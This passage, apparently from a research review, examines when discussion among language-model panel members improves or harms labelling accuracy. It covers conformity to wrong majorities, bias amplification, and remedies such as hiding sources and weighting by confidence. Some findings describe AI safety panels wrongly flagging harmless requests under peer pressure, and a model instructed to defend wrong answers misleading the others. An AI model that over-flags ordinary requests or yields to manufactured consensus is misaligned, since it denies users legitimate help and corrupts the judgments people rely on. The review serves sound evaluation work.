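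Some of the gaps between revising alone and discussion depend on how random the model's word choices are and how long its replies can be. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's word choices more random, revising alone fell to 60.0% on MMLU-Hard, while discussion scored 61.7%. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's replies in the last round of discussion were unusable, mostly because they reached the limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the lead of revising alone from 26.3 points to 3.3. Revising alone may still do better with larger models, though, since it beat discussion by 63.0% to 58.6% with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard.

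Discussion also failed to help on a task without an answer key. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compared three AI reports on each of 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Each paper's authors ranked the reports by usefulness without knowing which was which. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the others came from two debate tools that the researchers had built and expected to win. All three reports had the same template and a similar length.

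The authors preferred the single pass to the two tools by an average of 0.66 and 0.57 rank points, although one of the tools used about thirty times as many tokens. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had preregistered their plan. When Gemini ranked the reports instead, it put the tool that used the most tokens first, so a study that relied on this AI judge would have reached the opposite conclusion. The trial measured how useful the authors found the reports, not how accurately a panel labels items.

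### What defenders of discussion reply

Most of these experiments used copies of one small model, and defenders argue that different models benefit more from discussion. In one of the audited studies, by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, each call in a debate went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. The mixed debates averaged 76.7% over nine tests, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for debates within each model. But the study compared the mixed debates with single passes, not with a vote over separate answers from both models. When Ferreira and colleagues included such a vote in their study of 23 models, it did slightly better than discussion.

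The evidence for this reply is stronger in labelling tasks. When Tseng and colleagues had three different models label specialist texts, the labels after discussion were more accurate than a vote on the first-round labels. But the discussion used more model calls than the vote, which had only three labels per item. A vote over several labels from each model would have been a fairer comparison.

A trained moderator might make discussion more useful. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator to decide when to stop a debate and which answer to accept. Debates among copies of Llama-3.1-8B with this moderator scored higher overall than a single agent trained with the same reinforcement-learning method. Training alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but this comparison can't show whether it came from the debate or the extra samples.

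Defenders also argue that averages hide the hard cases, where the majority is wrong and a vote can't help. On GSM-Hard, discussion solved problems that revising alone did not in 3.4% of cases for Qwen, 5.0% for Llama and 5.7% for Ministral. The reverse happened more often, in 5.6%, 6.7% and 33.3% of cases respectively. Some differences would appear between any two runs of the same method. To benefit from the cases that discussion solves, a designer would need to identify them in advance and then show that extra votes on the same cases do worse.

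The best-supported answer is that discussion helps when members can check one another's reasons. Huang and colleagues showed how much a reliable check could help by having GPT-3.5 review its own answers on a test of common sense. When they used the answer key to stop it from changing right answers, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, two rounds of review lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 41.8%.

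Choi and colleagues did something similar with a panel by locking a member's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, the Qwen panel's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. Both results are upper limits, since no one has the answer key in real use. They also include some luck, because a member that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will eventually choose the right one.

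Practical checks are less complete. A program can run a piece of code or repeat a calculation, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested discussion with such checks on 80 Python tasks with split evidence. Discussion with checks scored 8.7 points higher than discussion with unrelated messages, but the confidence interval included zero (−1.3 to 18.8 points). A fair comparison must also give the check to the single model, which could draw samples until one passes. It is harder to check with a program whether an email makes a claim about a project.

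## When does discussion reinforce a shared bias?

Discussion reinforces a shared bias when members respond more to how many other members hold a view, or how often they read it, than to the reasons for it. Members who start with the same error can take one another's agreement as confirmation, and a member with the right label can switch to the majority's wrong one. Members may also accept one kind of error more readily than its opposite, so that, for example, most disputes end in a false positive. Even models from different companies share many errors, so wrong majorities are common enough to matter.

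### When members start with the same error

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examines debates about Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from a pile. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers could tell whether a debate had improved the choice. They asked each model for its move 20 times, then had copies of the model debate for three rounds. If a model had initially chosen a move more than half the time, it chose that move even more often after the debate, whether the move was good or bad.

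Their explanation imagines two copies comparing moves. If both prefer the same move, they keep it. If they differ, each move wins with a probability that depends on how popular it was before the debate. With p as a move's current popularity and p₀ as its starting popularity:

p in the next round = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p₀

Suppose the copies are labelling the email about release rules instead, and each has a 70% chance of wrongly flagging it. By the formula, this chance rises to 78% after one round, 85% after two and 90% after three. If the chance starts at 30%, it falls just as fast, reaching 10% after three rounds. The first round has the same effect as a majority vote of three independent members, and later rounds move the group further in the same direction.

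If a coin toss settled each dispute, ½ would replace p₀ and an answer's popularity would not change on average, as in Choi and colleagues' theorem. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the more popular answer wins most disputes. Oh and colleagues' formula fits their data closely, with an average error of −2.5%, but this doesn't prove that popularity itself persuades. A model may also write convincing arguments for the moves it often chooses.

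In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reinforcement in a task closer to labelling. A judge model scored two answers to the same prompt, a critic challenged its verdict, and the judge then kept or revised it, for three rounds in all. To measure bias, the researchers changed something that should not affect the verdict and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, added a sentence about which answer most people preferred, or asked the judge to reason before scoring.

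The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same when copies of DeepSeek-V3 played both judge and critic.

| Change to the prompt | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| One answer padded | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Majority preference added | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning requested first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

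The researchers tested nine pairings of judge and critic on two datasets. Consistency fell after the first round in all 72 comparisons, and later rounds did little to restore it.

Part of this drop may be noise. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable without pushing them in a particular direction. Running the same debate twice with the same prompt would show how much the verdicts vary by chance. Reasoning before giving a verdict can also lead to a justified change in it.

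A further test suggests that the critic's own bias matters. When GPT-4o-mini debated itself on one dataset, its consistency after the answers were swapped fell from 79.3% to 64.8%. When it debated a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers, its consistency rose instead to 83.1%. With the same critic, however, Llama-3.3-70B's consistency fell from 82.3% to 78.8% on the other dataset.

### A threshold for biased consensus

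A weak bias can grow into near-unanimity if members follow one another closely enough. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model that physicists use to explain how atoms in a magnet line up. Members choose between two labels. The group's lean, m, is 1 if everyone chooses the label that the bias favours, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone chooses the other label. On average, the lean changes from round to round as follows:

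m in the next round = tanh(k × m + b), where k = λρN / T

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and b represents each member's own bias. The number k measures how strongly the group influences each member. It increases with the members' tendency to conform (λ), the share of colleagues each one sees (ρ) and the size of the group (N), and it decreases as the sampling temperature (T) rises. Once k passes about 1, a small lean in the group reinforces itself.

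Suppose b is 0.05, so a member working alone would choose the favoured label 52.5% of the time. The group settles at about 55% if k is 0.5, and at about 94% if k is 1.5. In a real panel of three to ten members, chance variation makes the change at the threshold less sharp.

Okawa tested the model on choices with no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or deciding whether Jane or John should organise the catering. Any lopsided consensus must therefore come from bias. At low temperatures, groups became nearly unanimous even when the bias was weak.

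The same thing happened when six copies of GPT-3.5 judged whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the better answer. At a temperature of 0.1, an initial preference for GPT-3.5's answers became a consensus within one or two rounds. Agreement with human judgments was also lower at temperatures below 0.5. This matters for classification because researchers often set the temperature at or near 0 to make labels repeatable.

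Conformity may not explain all of this, because a low temperature makes copies of one model give similar answers even before they communicate. Okawa also estimated a negative λ for the GPT models, meaning they tended to move away from the majority, yet copies of GPT-4.1 Nano still reached a biased consensus at low temperatures. The models in these experiments shared only their choices, without reasons, and had no expert roles, so a panel that exchanges arguments might have a different threshold.

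### When a right member faces a wrong majority

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often a panel member abandons a correct answer when others disagree. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, and each answered again after reading the answers of six invented colleagues. The colleagues were all right, all wrong or split. In the split version, three chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

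| Model | Right answers abandoned, colleagues split | Right answers abandoned, all colleagues wrong | Wrong answers corrected, colleagues split | Wrong answers corrected, all colleagues right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
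| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Models made harmful revisions 47 percentage points more often when the other models were unanimously wrong than when they were split. They made corrective revisions only 19 points more often when the others were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the split group was not neutral. The right answer had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so the votes already favored corrections over harmful changes. Models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when the group was unanimously wrong and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when it was unanimously right, a gap of 11 points. Qwen adopted almost any unanimous answer, while Gemma resisted right and wrong ones alike.

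Qu et al. suggest two explanations for the remaining gap. The model's colleagues gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make the model doubt its own answer but not to help it solve a problem it got wrong. The questions it first got wrong were also probably harder.

When all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, models that had started with a different wrong answer also switched to it 56.8% of the time. In a task with several categories, discussion can therefore turn scattered errors into a shared one, which a vote cannot correct.

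Titles made an answer more influential whether or not it was right. The researchers gave some colleagues titles such as "team leader" and had those without titles give the opposite answer. As the number of titled colleagues rose from one to five, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to their answer when it was right and about 28 points more likely when it was wrong. Expert roles in a panel could likewise give a member's label more weight without making it more accurate.

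Prompting the models to reason further reduced both harmful and corrective revisions, so it did not make them more selective. Step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when all colleagues gave the same wrong answer, but it also reduced corrective revisions. A final request to reconsider reduced harmful revisions to 41.2%, but it also reduced corrective revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% when all colleagues gave the right answer.

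### Harmful revisions in real debates

Invented colleagues can't explain or revise their answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied real debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Ten groups of three, some with copies of one model and some mixed, each debated for two rounds. The table compares the majority vote on their first answers with the majority vote after the debate.

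| Test | Groups that got worse | Groups that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10 | 0 | −3.4 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 3 | −3.4 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 6 | +0.3 points |

The largest loss was on MMLU, where the score of a group with one copy of Llama and two of the weaker Mistral fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The score of a group with three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a percentage point on every test.

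When members changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling members that they would earn a payoff for each right answer. This did not noticeably reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases it increased them.

The better results in mathematics fit the idea that discussion helps when members can check one another's reasons. But checkable reasons don't guarantee an improvement. On GSM8K, discussion raised Mistral's accuracy from 43.6% to 46.4% but lowered the accuracy of three copies of Llama from 87.6% to 84.2%.

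### Re-asking and repeated text

A panel member that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered those questions again in three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasons.

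Members who reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers. Among those who kept their answer when alone, 29.3% switched to a colleague's answer after seeing the others' choices. Of the changes that followed the colleagues' answers, 55% came from members who had also changed their answer when alone.

How often a model changes its answers without discussion depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

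A panel member might also respond to repeated text rather than to colleagues. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the colleagues and left only the answer. Six open models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters answered questions, read a short block of text and answered again. The table shows how often they changed a correct answer.

| Text between the two answers | Right answers abandoned |
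|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An answer that was not among the options | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer six times, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from six named colleagues | 66.8% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained without any speaker, and numbering the speakers reduced it. The expert panel added about 13 points. The effect seems to depend on whether the text looks like evidence. In a smaller test, two of the models abandoned 98.9% of their right answers when a retrieved reference supported the wrong answer, but 52.0% when the prompt described the same text as an unrelated random string.

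These results weaken the comparison with human conformity, but panels are still at risk. If three members wrongly flag an email, the transcript contains the wrong label three times, and a summary may repeat it again. In another small test by Hu and Qu, a single unattributed line misled the models 91.6% of the time, compared with 62.7% for six differently named speakers. One member's mistake could therefore influence the panel as much as a real majority would if the transcript or summary presents it as fact.

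When the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they also became confident in the wrong one, giving it an average probability of 92%. A judge that weighted votes by confidence would have given these errors a lot of weight.

### When flags persuade more than clearances

Models may be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. The safety-panel experiment by Hu and Qu tested this with six open models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model first judged items from six datasets on its own, then judged them again after a message from six invented colleagues. The colleagues all gave the wrong label in one version of the message and all abstained in the control version.

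The table shows how often the models wrongly flagged harmless items. The last column gives the result expected from a majority vote if the models' errors were independent.

| Condition | Average member | Majority vote | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent colleagues | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six colleagues with the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

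When the models received no message, voting removed a good share of the false positives, but much less than it would have if the models had made different mistakes. The average model's false positive rate then rose by 20 points when its colleagues were silent. On three of the datasets, Gemma's average harm rating for harmless items rose from 0.6 to 7.6 out of 10. Reading an item a second time can therefore make some models more likely to judge it harmful, even before any discussion begins.

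One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when working alone, and all six flagged it after the colleagues called it unsafe. The models were no less likely to change their answers on obvious cases than on borderline ones. On three datasets, they flipped 85.7% of the items they had rated zero for harm and 65.0% of those they had rated higher.

Hu and Qu then measured how often a model switched to its colleagues' label when that label differed from the one it had given when they were silent. Models switched 75.3% of the time when their colleagues flagged the item, but only 16.8% of the time when their colleagues cleared it. On harmful items, wrong messages raised the average member's miss rate from 8.2% to 22.1%. Because the panel decided by majority vote, its miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

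Such an imbalance could affect a panel's decisions. Suppose one of two members flags an email and the other passes it. In each round, a member that has passed the email adopts its colleague's flag 40% of the time, while a member that has flagged it withdraws the flag 10% of the time. After one round, both flag the email in 36% of cases and both pass it in 6%. If they continued until they agreed, they would flag the email six times as often as they passed it, whether or not it belonged in the category.

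The size of the imbalance varies greatly between models. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B adopted flags far more readily than clearances. Qwen2.5-7B followed both, and Qwen2.5-32B rarely followed either. OLMo-2-7B could not be tested for flags because it had already flagged every available item when its colleagues were silent. Flags and clearances were also tested on different mixtures of items and models, so the overall percentages describe this group of models rather than general rates.

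The source of a message can also change the direction in which a model revises its answers. When a single supposed senior authority called harmful items safe, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 99.4% of its correct flags and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 75.8%, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B withdrew none.

The colleagues in this experiment were fixed text, so they could not answer an objection or withdraw a mistaken flag. A panel in which all six colleagues are wrong is also an extreme case. When four of the models were tested with one wrong colleague, the rate at which they flagged items they had first called safe rose by about 12 percentage points.

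The main experiment used small models, and four proprietary OpenAI models gave very different results. When six other panel members gave the wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged every harmless item it had first called safe. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o mini did so for 78% to 95% of such items, GPT-5.4 mini for 12% to 58%, and GPT-4.1 mini for 8% to 20%. Each figure is based on about 40 items. The newest model, GPT-5.4 mini, was not the most resistant, so a model's release date doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in a panel.

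Discussion can also favour removing flags over adding them. In the panel that looked for delusions in audio diaries, for example, one simulated expert dropped a correct flag in response to another's argument. Researchers therefore need to measure whether discussion tends to add or remove flags for each task.

### Agreement with fewer facts

Members may agree more because they have stopped mentioning the facts that complicated the question. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 controversies from the news. They broke each case into short factual statements, marked those that could change the judgment, and divided the statements among the members. They also told each member to start by arguing yes or no.

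The table shows the share of these critical facts that at least one member still mentioned after each round, when every member could read all the others' messages.

| Model and topic | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, moral dilemmas | 79% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3, moral dilemmas | 93% | 77% |
| Gemini 3, news | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5, moral dilemmas | 95% | 78% |
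| Qwen 3.5, news | 92% | 72% |

Individual members dropped even more facts than the group did. After three rounds of discussing moral dilemmas, the average GPT-4.1 member still mentioned only 18% of its own critical facts. GPT-4.1 groups lost more facts when members passed messages along a chain, retaining 27% of the critical facts about news stories.

The members' positions also became more alike, and they disagreed less than participants in comparable real online discussions. Their final positions were close to those the underlying model tended to favour, even though the researchers had assigned opposing positions at the start. Telling one member to argue for a flag and another to argue against it may therefore create a disagreement that disappears during discussion, leaving the model's usual bias in place.

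When members of a labelling panel stop mentioning a fact, they can usually still find it by rereading the item, and they sometimes leave facts out only to be brief. The judgment of which facts were critical was also uncertain, since it agreed with human annotators about 77% of the time. Omissions matter more when members hold different evidence, or when they see only a summary or the latest messages.

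### When corrections outnumber new errors

Discussion sometimes does more good than harm. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, some panel members kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone but changed it after seeing the other members' answers. More of these changes were corrective than harmful.

| When the member changed its answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
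|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing colleagues' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after also reading their reasons | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Corrections outnumbered harmful revisions by a wider margin when members reconsidered alone, and harmful revisions were slightly more common among members that changed only after reading reasons. Reasons can make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. In a test on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, it adopted a colleague's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87.0% when it also read a plausible but mistaken argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were also easier to mislead with an argument, although both adopted the wrong answer less often than GPT-4o.

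The counts after seeing colleagues' answers partly reflect how many members were wrong to begin with. Of the members that had kept their answer when alone, 1,811 were wrong and 1,466 were right. After seeing their colleagues' answers, 19% of the wrong members switched to the right answer and 20% of the right members switched to a wrong one. At these rates, the revision threshold, above which discussion lowers accuracy, is about 49%. These members started at 45% accuracy, so discussion helped them slightly, but it would have hurt a group that started at 80%.

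When a member was wrong, no other member had the right answer in 49% of cases, so the member could not learn it from them. Hao and colleagues therefore excluded these cases and adjusted for how many other members shared each member's first answer. With these changes, wrong members adopted the right answer 33% of the time, while right members adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. Corrections were at least as common as harmful revisions in all eight combinations of model and test, but only the main experiment had enough data to make the difference clear.

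This is good evidence that models do not simply follow whatever they read. Ferreira and colleagues' larger set of debates also had more corrective revisions than harmful ones. But in Hao and colleagues' study, the gains did not make the group's decision more accurate. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions whether members reconsidered alone or read one another's answers and reasons. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

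### Signs that discussion will reinforce an error

The number of other members who support an answer predicts harmful revision better than a member's own confidence does. Hao and colleagues studied GPT-4o members that started with the right answer and kept it when alone. The size of the largest group supporting the same wrong answer was one of the best predictors of which members would switch to a wrong answer. In Hu and Qu's tests of repeated text, initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would flip. When an answer that later flipped was compared with one that didn't, both chosen at random, the one that flipped had lower initial confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

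A designer with a sample of labelled items can look for several signs before using a panel:

- On some recognisable kind of item, most members give the wrong label in the first round. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a member's four colleagues were right, its accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.
- Members change their labels when their colleagues abstain. If they mostly add flags, as the models in the safety-panel experiment did, a second round will raise false positives even without any argument.
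- Members adopt flags and clearances at clearly different rates when each label is equally well supported. The panel will then tend to move towards the label that members adopt more readily.
- Later messages repeat the labels but mention fewer details from the item. Members then have little to go on except the number of colleagues on each side.
- Copies of one model all see one another's labels at a low temperature. In Okawa's model, adding more copies that conform in the same way makes a biased consensus more likely.

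## How should a panel be built and tested?

A designer can try to stop discussion from spreading a shared error by changing what members see, how much weight they give it, or how the panel turns their answers into a label. Published remedies typically gain a few percentage points over a majority vote. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on questions with a known answer rather than on labelling, so a designer needs to test any remedy on items like their own before relying on it.

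### Hiding who said what

In most panels, the prompt tells each member which earlier answer was its own and which came from colleagues. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed this information. They also extended their earlier model of discussion, in which every answer a member reads adds one to its weight for that label. In the new version, a colleague's answer adds w_c and the member's own answer adds w_s. When a member and one colleague disagree, the chance of adopting the colleague's answer minus the chance of keeping its own is:

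difference = (belief in colleague's answer − belief in own answer + w_c − w_s) / total weight

If the member can't tell whose answer is whose, w_c equals w_s and only the beliefs matter.

In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, members favoured a colleague's answer more when they knew its source. The effect was largest when copies of Qwen2.5-32B answered questions on professional medicine. With sources shown, members that disagreed with a colleague adopted its answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. With sources hidden, they adopted the colleague's answer 51% of the time and kept their own 49%.

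Hiding the sources on that test also cut the rate of harmful revisions by 64% and the rate of corrective ones by only 15%. Similar reductions could turn a panel's loss into a gain. In the earlier example, members started at 80% accuracy and lost four points, because right members became wrong 10% of the time and wrong members became right 20% of the time. The same proportional cuts would lower those rates to 3.6% and 17%, and the members would gain about half a point instead.

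Making answers anonymous doesn't hide how often each one appears. In Hu and Qu's experiments, a wrong answer repeated six times misled models about as often when it was attributed to no one as when it was attributed to six named colleagues. Hiding sources in a panel of role-played experts also hides their roles, so members would have to judge the linguist's point about the email without knowing that a linguist had made it.

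### Weighting answers by confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), panel members attached a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer so that other members could give more weight to confident answers. This helps only if confident answers are right more often than less confident ones.

The earlier example of three members shows why. Each began with a weight of 8 on the right label and 2 on the wrong one, and discussion left its average chance of being right at 80%. If each answer adds its confidence to its label's weight instead of adding one, and right answers carry a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5, the average chance rises to 81.5% after one round. If those confidences are swapped, it falls to 78.5%. The second case is a real danger, since the models that Hu and Qu misled gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 92%.

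Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models to report confidence more accurately. Up to a scaling factor, the reward for an answer with confidence w was log(w) if it was right and log(1 − w) if it was wrong. An answer with confidence 0.9 receives a reward of −0.11 if right and −2.30 if wrong, while one with confidence 0.5 receives −0.69 either way, so a model that overstates its confidence is penalized heavily when it is wrong. The training also rewarded right answers after discussion, so that members would learn to use the other members' confidence scores.

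They combined this with more varied starting answers, by sampling ten answers and starting the debate with the set of five with the most different answers. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

With both changes, the panels beat a majority vote by about 2.5 points on average across 16 combinations of model and test, with gains from 0.2 to 7.1 points. Varied starting answers alone, which need no training, gained about one point. The comparison with the vote favours the panels, because five members debating for five rounds produce far more answers than the vote used, and the voting models had no extra training. A fairer control used the same varied answers and trained the models to pick the best one, without rewarding accurate confidence. It scored about 1.6 points below the full method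 on average.

Choosing varied starting answers is less promising for yes-or-no labels. If all ten readings flag the email about release rules, there is no other label to choose. If nine pass an email and one flags it, choosing for variety always brings the flag into the discussion, whether or not it is right.

### Passing on only the dissent

A related remedy filters the messages between rounds. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model reads all the answers and the latest majority vote, then picks the members whose answers differ most from the majority and from one another. The system passes on only those members' messages, unchanged. If two members flag an email and one clears it, the two that flagged it might read only the message from the one that cleared it. Members also see the latest vote and a score for how uncertain each answer was.

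With four members, this method beat a majority vote by an average of 1.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the model. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained the most. These figures use the better of two rounds, which slightly overstates the gain because a designer has to choose the number of rounds in advance. One of the six tests was a labelling task, in which models judged which of two replies people would prefer. On that test, Falcon3-7B did worse with the filter (49.6%) than with a majority vote (54.3%), while the other three models gained 0.6 to 2.3 points.

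The filter gives a minority more prominence than its share of the panel would, which helps only if the minority is right often enough. If one member of three wrongly flags an email, the other two may read only the mistaken argument. This risk is greater with models that adopt flags more readily than clearances, as several did in the safety-panel experiment.

### Auditing the reasoning

An auditor that compares reasons can choose a minority's answer without assuming that the minority is right. Yang and colleagues tested such an auditor on mathematics. Their system splits each member's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, forming a tree in which members share a branch until they disagree. At each fork, the auditor reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each side. For the email about release rules, the fork would come where members disagree about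 whether the writer makes a claim about a project.

The auditor used 973 tokens per problem because it read only the forks, while a judge that read every member's full reasoning used 1,762. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks where the more popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it couldn't learn to follow the majority.

On the test where the auditor rescued 65% of right minorities, it also overturned 2.7% of right majorities, so it raises accuracy unless right majorities outnumber right minorities by more than about 24 to 1. On the test where it rescued 82%, it overturned 8.3%, so the limit is about 10 to 1. Strong models come closer to these limits because their majorities are wrong less often. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the average gain was only about half a point. An auditor can also do little when every member makes the same mistake.

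### Adding a stronger member

A stronger model can supply answers that the other panel members lack. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its skill the others absorb. The study replaced one of three identical members with a different model, then compared how much the other two improved with how much they improved when all three were identical. This subtracts the corrections that the two would have made anyway.

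Across nine pairings on mathematics, the added model raised the other models' accuracy by 9.6 points on average when it was the stronger model and by 0.5 points when it wasn't. The gain was roughly proportional to the added model's lead in accuracy multiplied by how often a wrong model became right when the added model had started with the right answer. In a further test, this rate was about 60% for Qwen2.5-7B when paired with either of two stronger models. The model with a 9-point lead raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8 points, and the model with a 22-point lead raised it by 17.

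A weaker model can still change the answers of stronger models on a panel. On 300 questions that required combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B joined two copies of Gemma-3-12B, which was 11 points more accurate than Qwen. The Gemma copies corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they did in an all-Gemma panel (9.7 points more), but they also abandoned a larger share of their right ones (9.3 points more). The net gain was 1.2 points.

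A strong member can harm the panel when it is wrong. After four rounds with GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen's accuracy was 21 points higher than in a panel of its own copies. When the researchers told GPT-OSS to defend a wrong answer, Qwen's accuracy was 6 points lower than in the panel of copies. A strong member that was not told to do this would mislead the others less often, but they may follow it as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

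Using the stronger model alone is usually better than using a panel. In nine pairings where the newcomer was stronger, the panel's best round beat a single answer from the newcomer only three times, and the panels used 41 to 87 times as many tokens. Anyone with enough labelled items to measure how much stronger the newcomer is also knows which model to use.

### Filtering out harmful revisions

Hu (2026) explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why it is difficult to let panel members revise freely and then block the harmful changes. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions would also have to identify which first answers were right.

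A model's stated confidence, word probabilities and internal activations only imperfectly indicate whether its answer is right. Hu measured how well they do so with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Hu's best values across six model families were between 0.64 and 0.89.

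Filtering revisions by such scores also blocks many corrective ones. If the scores for harmful and corrective revisions follow normal curves of equal width, a filter that blocks 95% of harmful revisions would also block 46% of corrective ones at an AUROC of 0.89, and 87% at 0.64. Hu's filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions and blocked most of the corrective ones. A classifier given the models' written reasons for revising did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. Altering the models' internal activations to raise or lower their self-trust changed how often they revised, but harmful and corrective revisions rose and fell together.

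Hu showed members how many colleagues had chosen each answer and, in some versions, those colleagues' average confidence, but didn't show them any arguments. A good argument could give a member evidence that its own confidence doesn't reflect. Hu's result also doesn't apply to checks that bring in outside information, such as a program that confirms that a quoted passage appears in the email. Avoiding unanimous wrong answers helped too. Members made harmful revisions about 2.2 times as often when their colleagues all gave the same wrong answer as when the colleagues were split.

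### Choosing which items to discuss

Discussion would take less compute and be safer if a panel could limit it to the items that need it. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether disagreement among three votes identifies those items. Two small models each answered 300 questions, both by a vote of three samples and by a debate between two members with a moderator. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

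| First three votes | Questions | Only debate right | Only vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate helped only when all three votes differed. It corrected wrong answers at a fairly similar rate in every row, but it rarely made correct answers wrong when there was no majority. Debating only those questions and voting on the rest beat the better of always voting and always debating by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral 3 8B. Neither gain was statistically significant. Choosing perfectly between vote and debate for each question would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points, respectively.

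This is discouraging for labelling, because three votes on a yes-or-no label always produce a majority, and debate did slightly more harm than good in both rows where a majority existed. Of the 47 questions that only debate got right, 17 had unanimous wrong votes, so no measure of disagreement could have identified them.

Hu and colleagues also asked Llama for one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then whether the answer should change. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but a test that always gives the same result can't select items for discussion.

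### Sending disagreements to people

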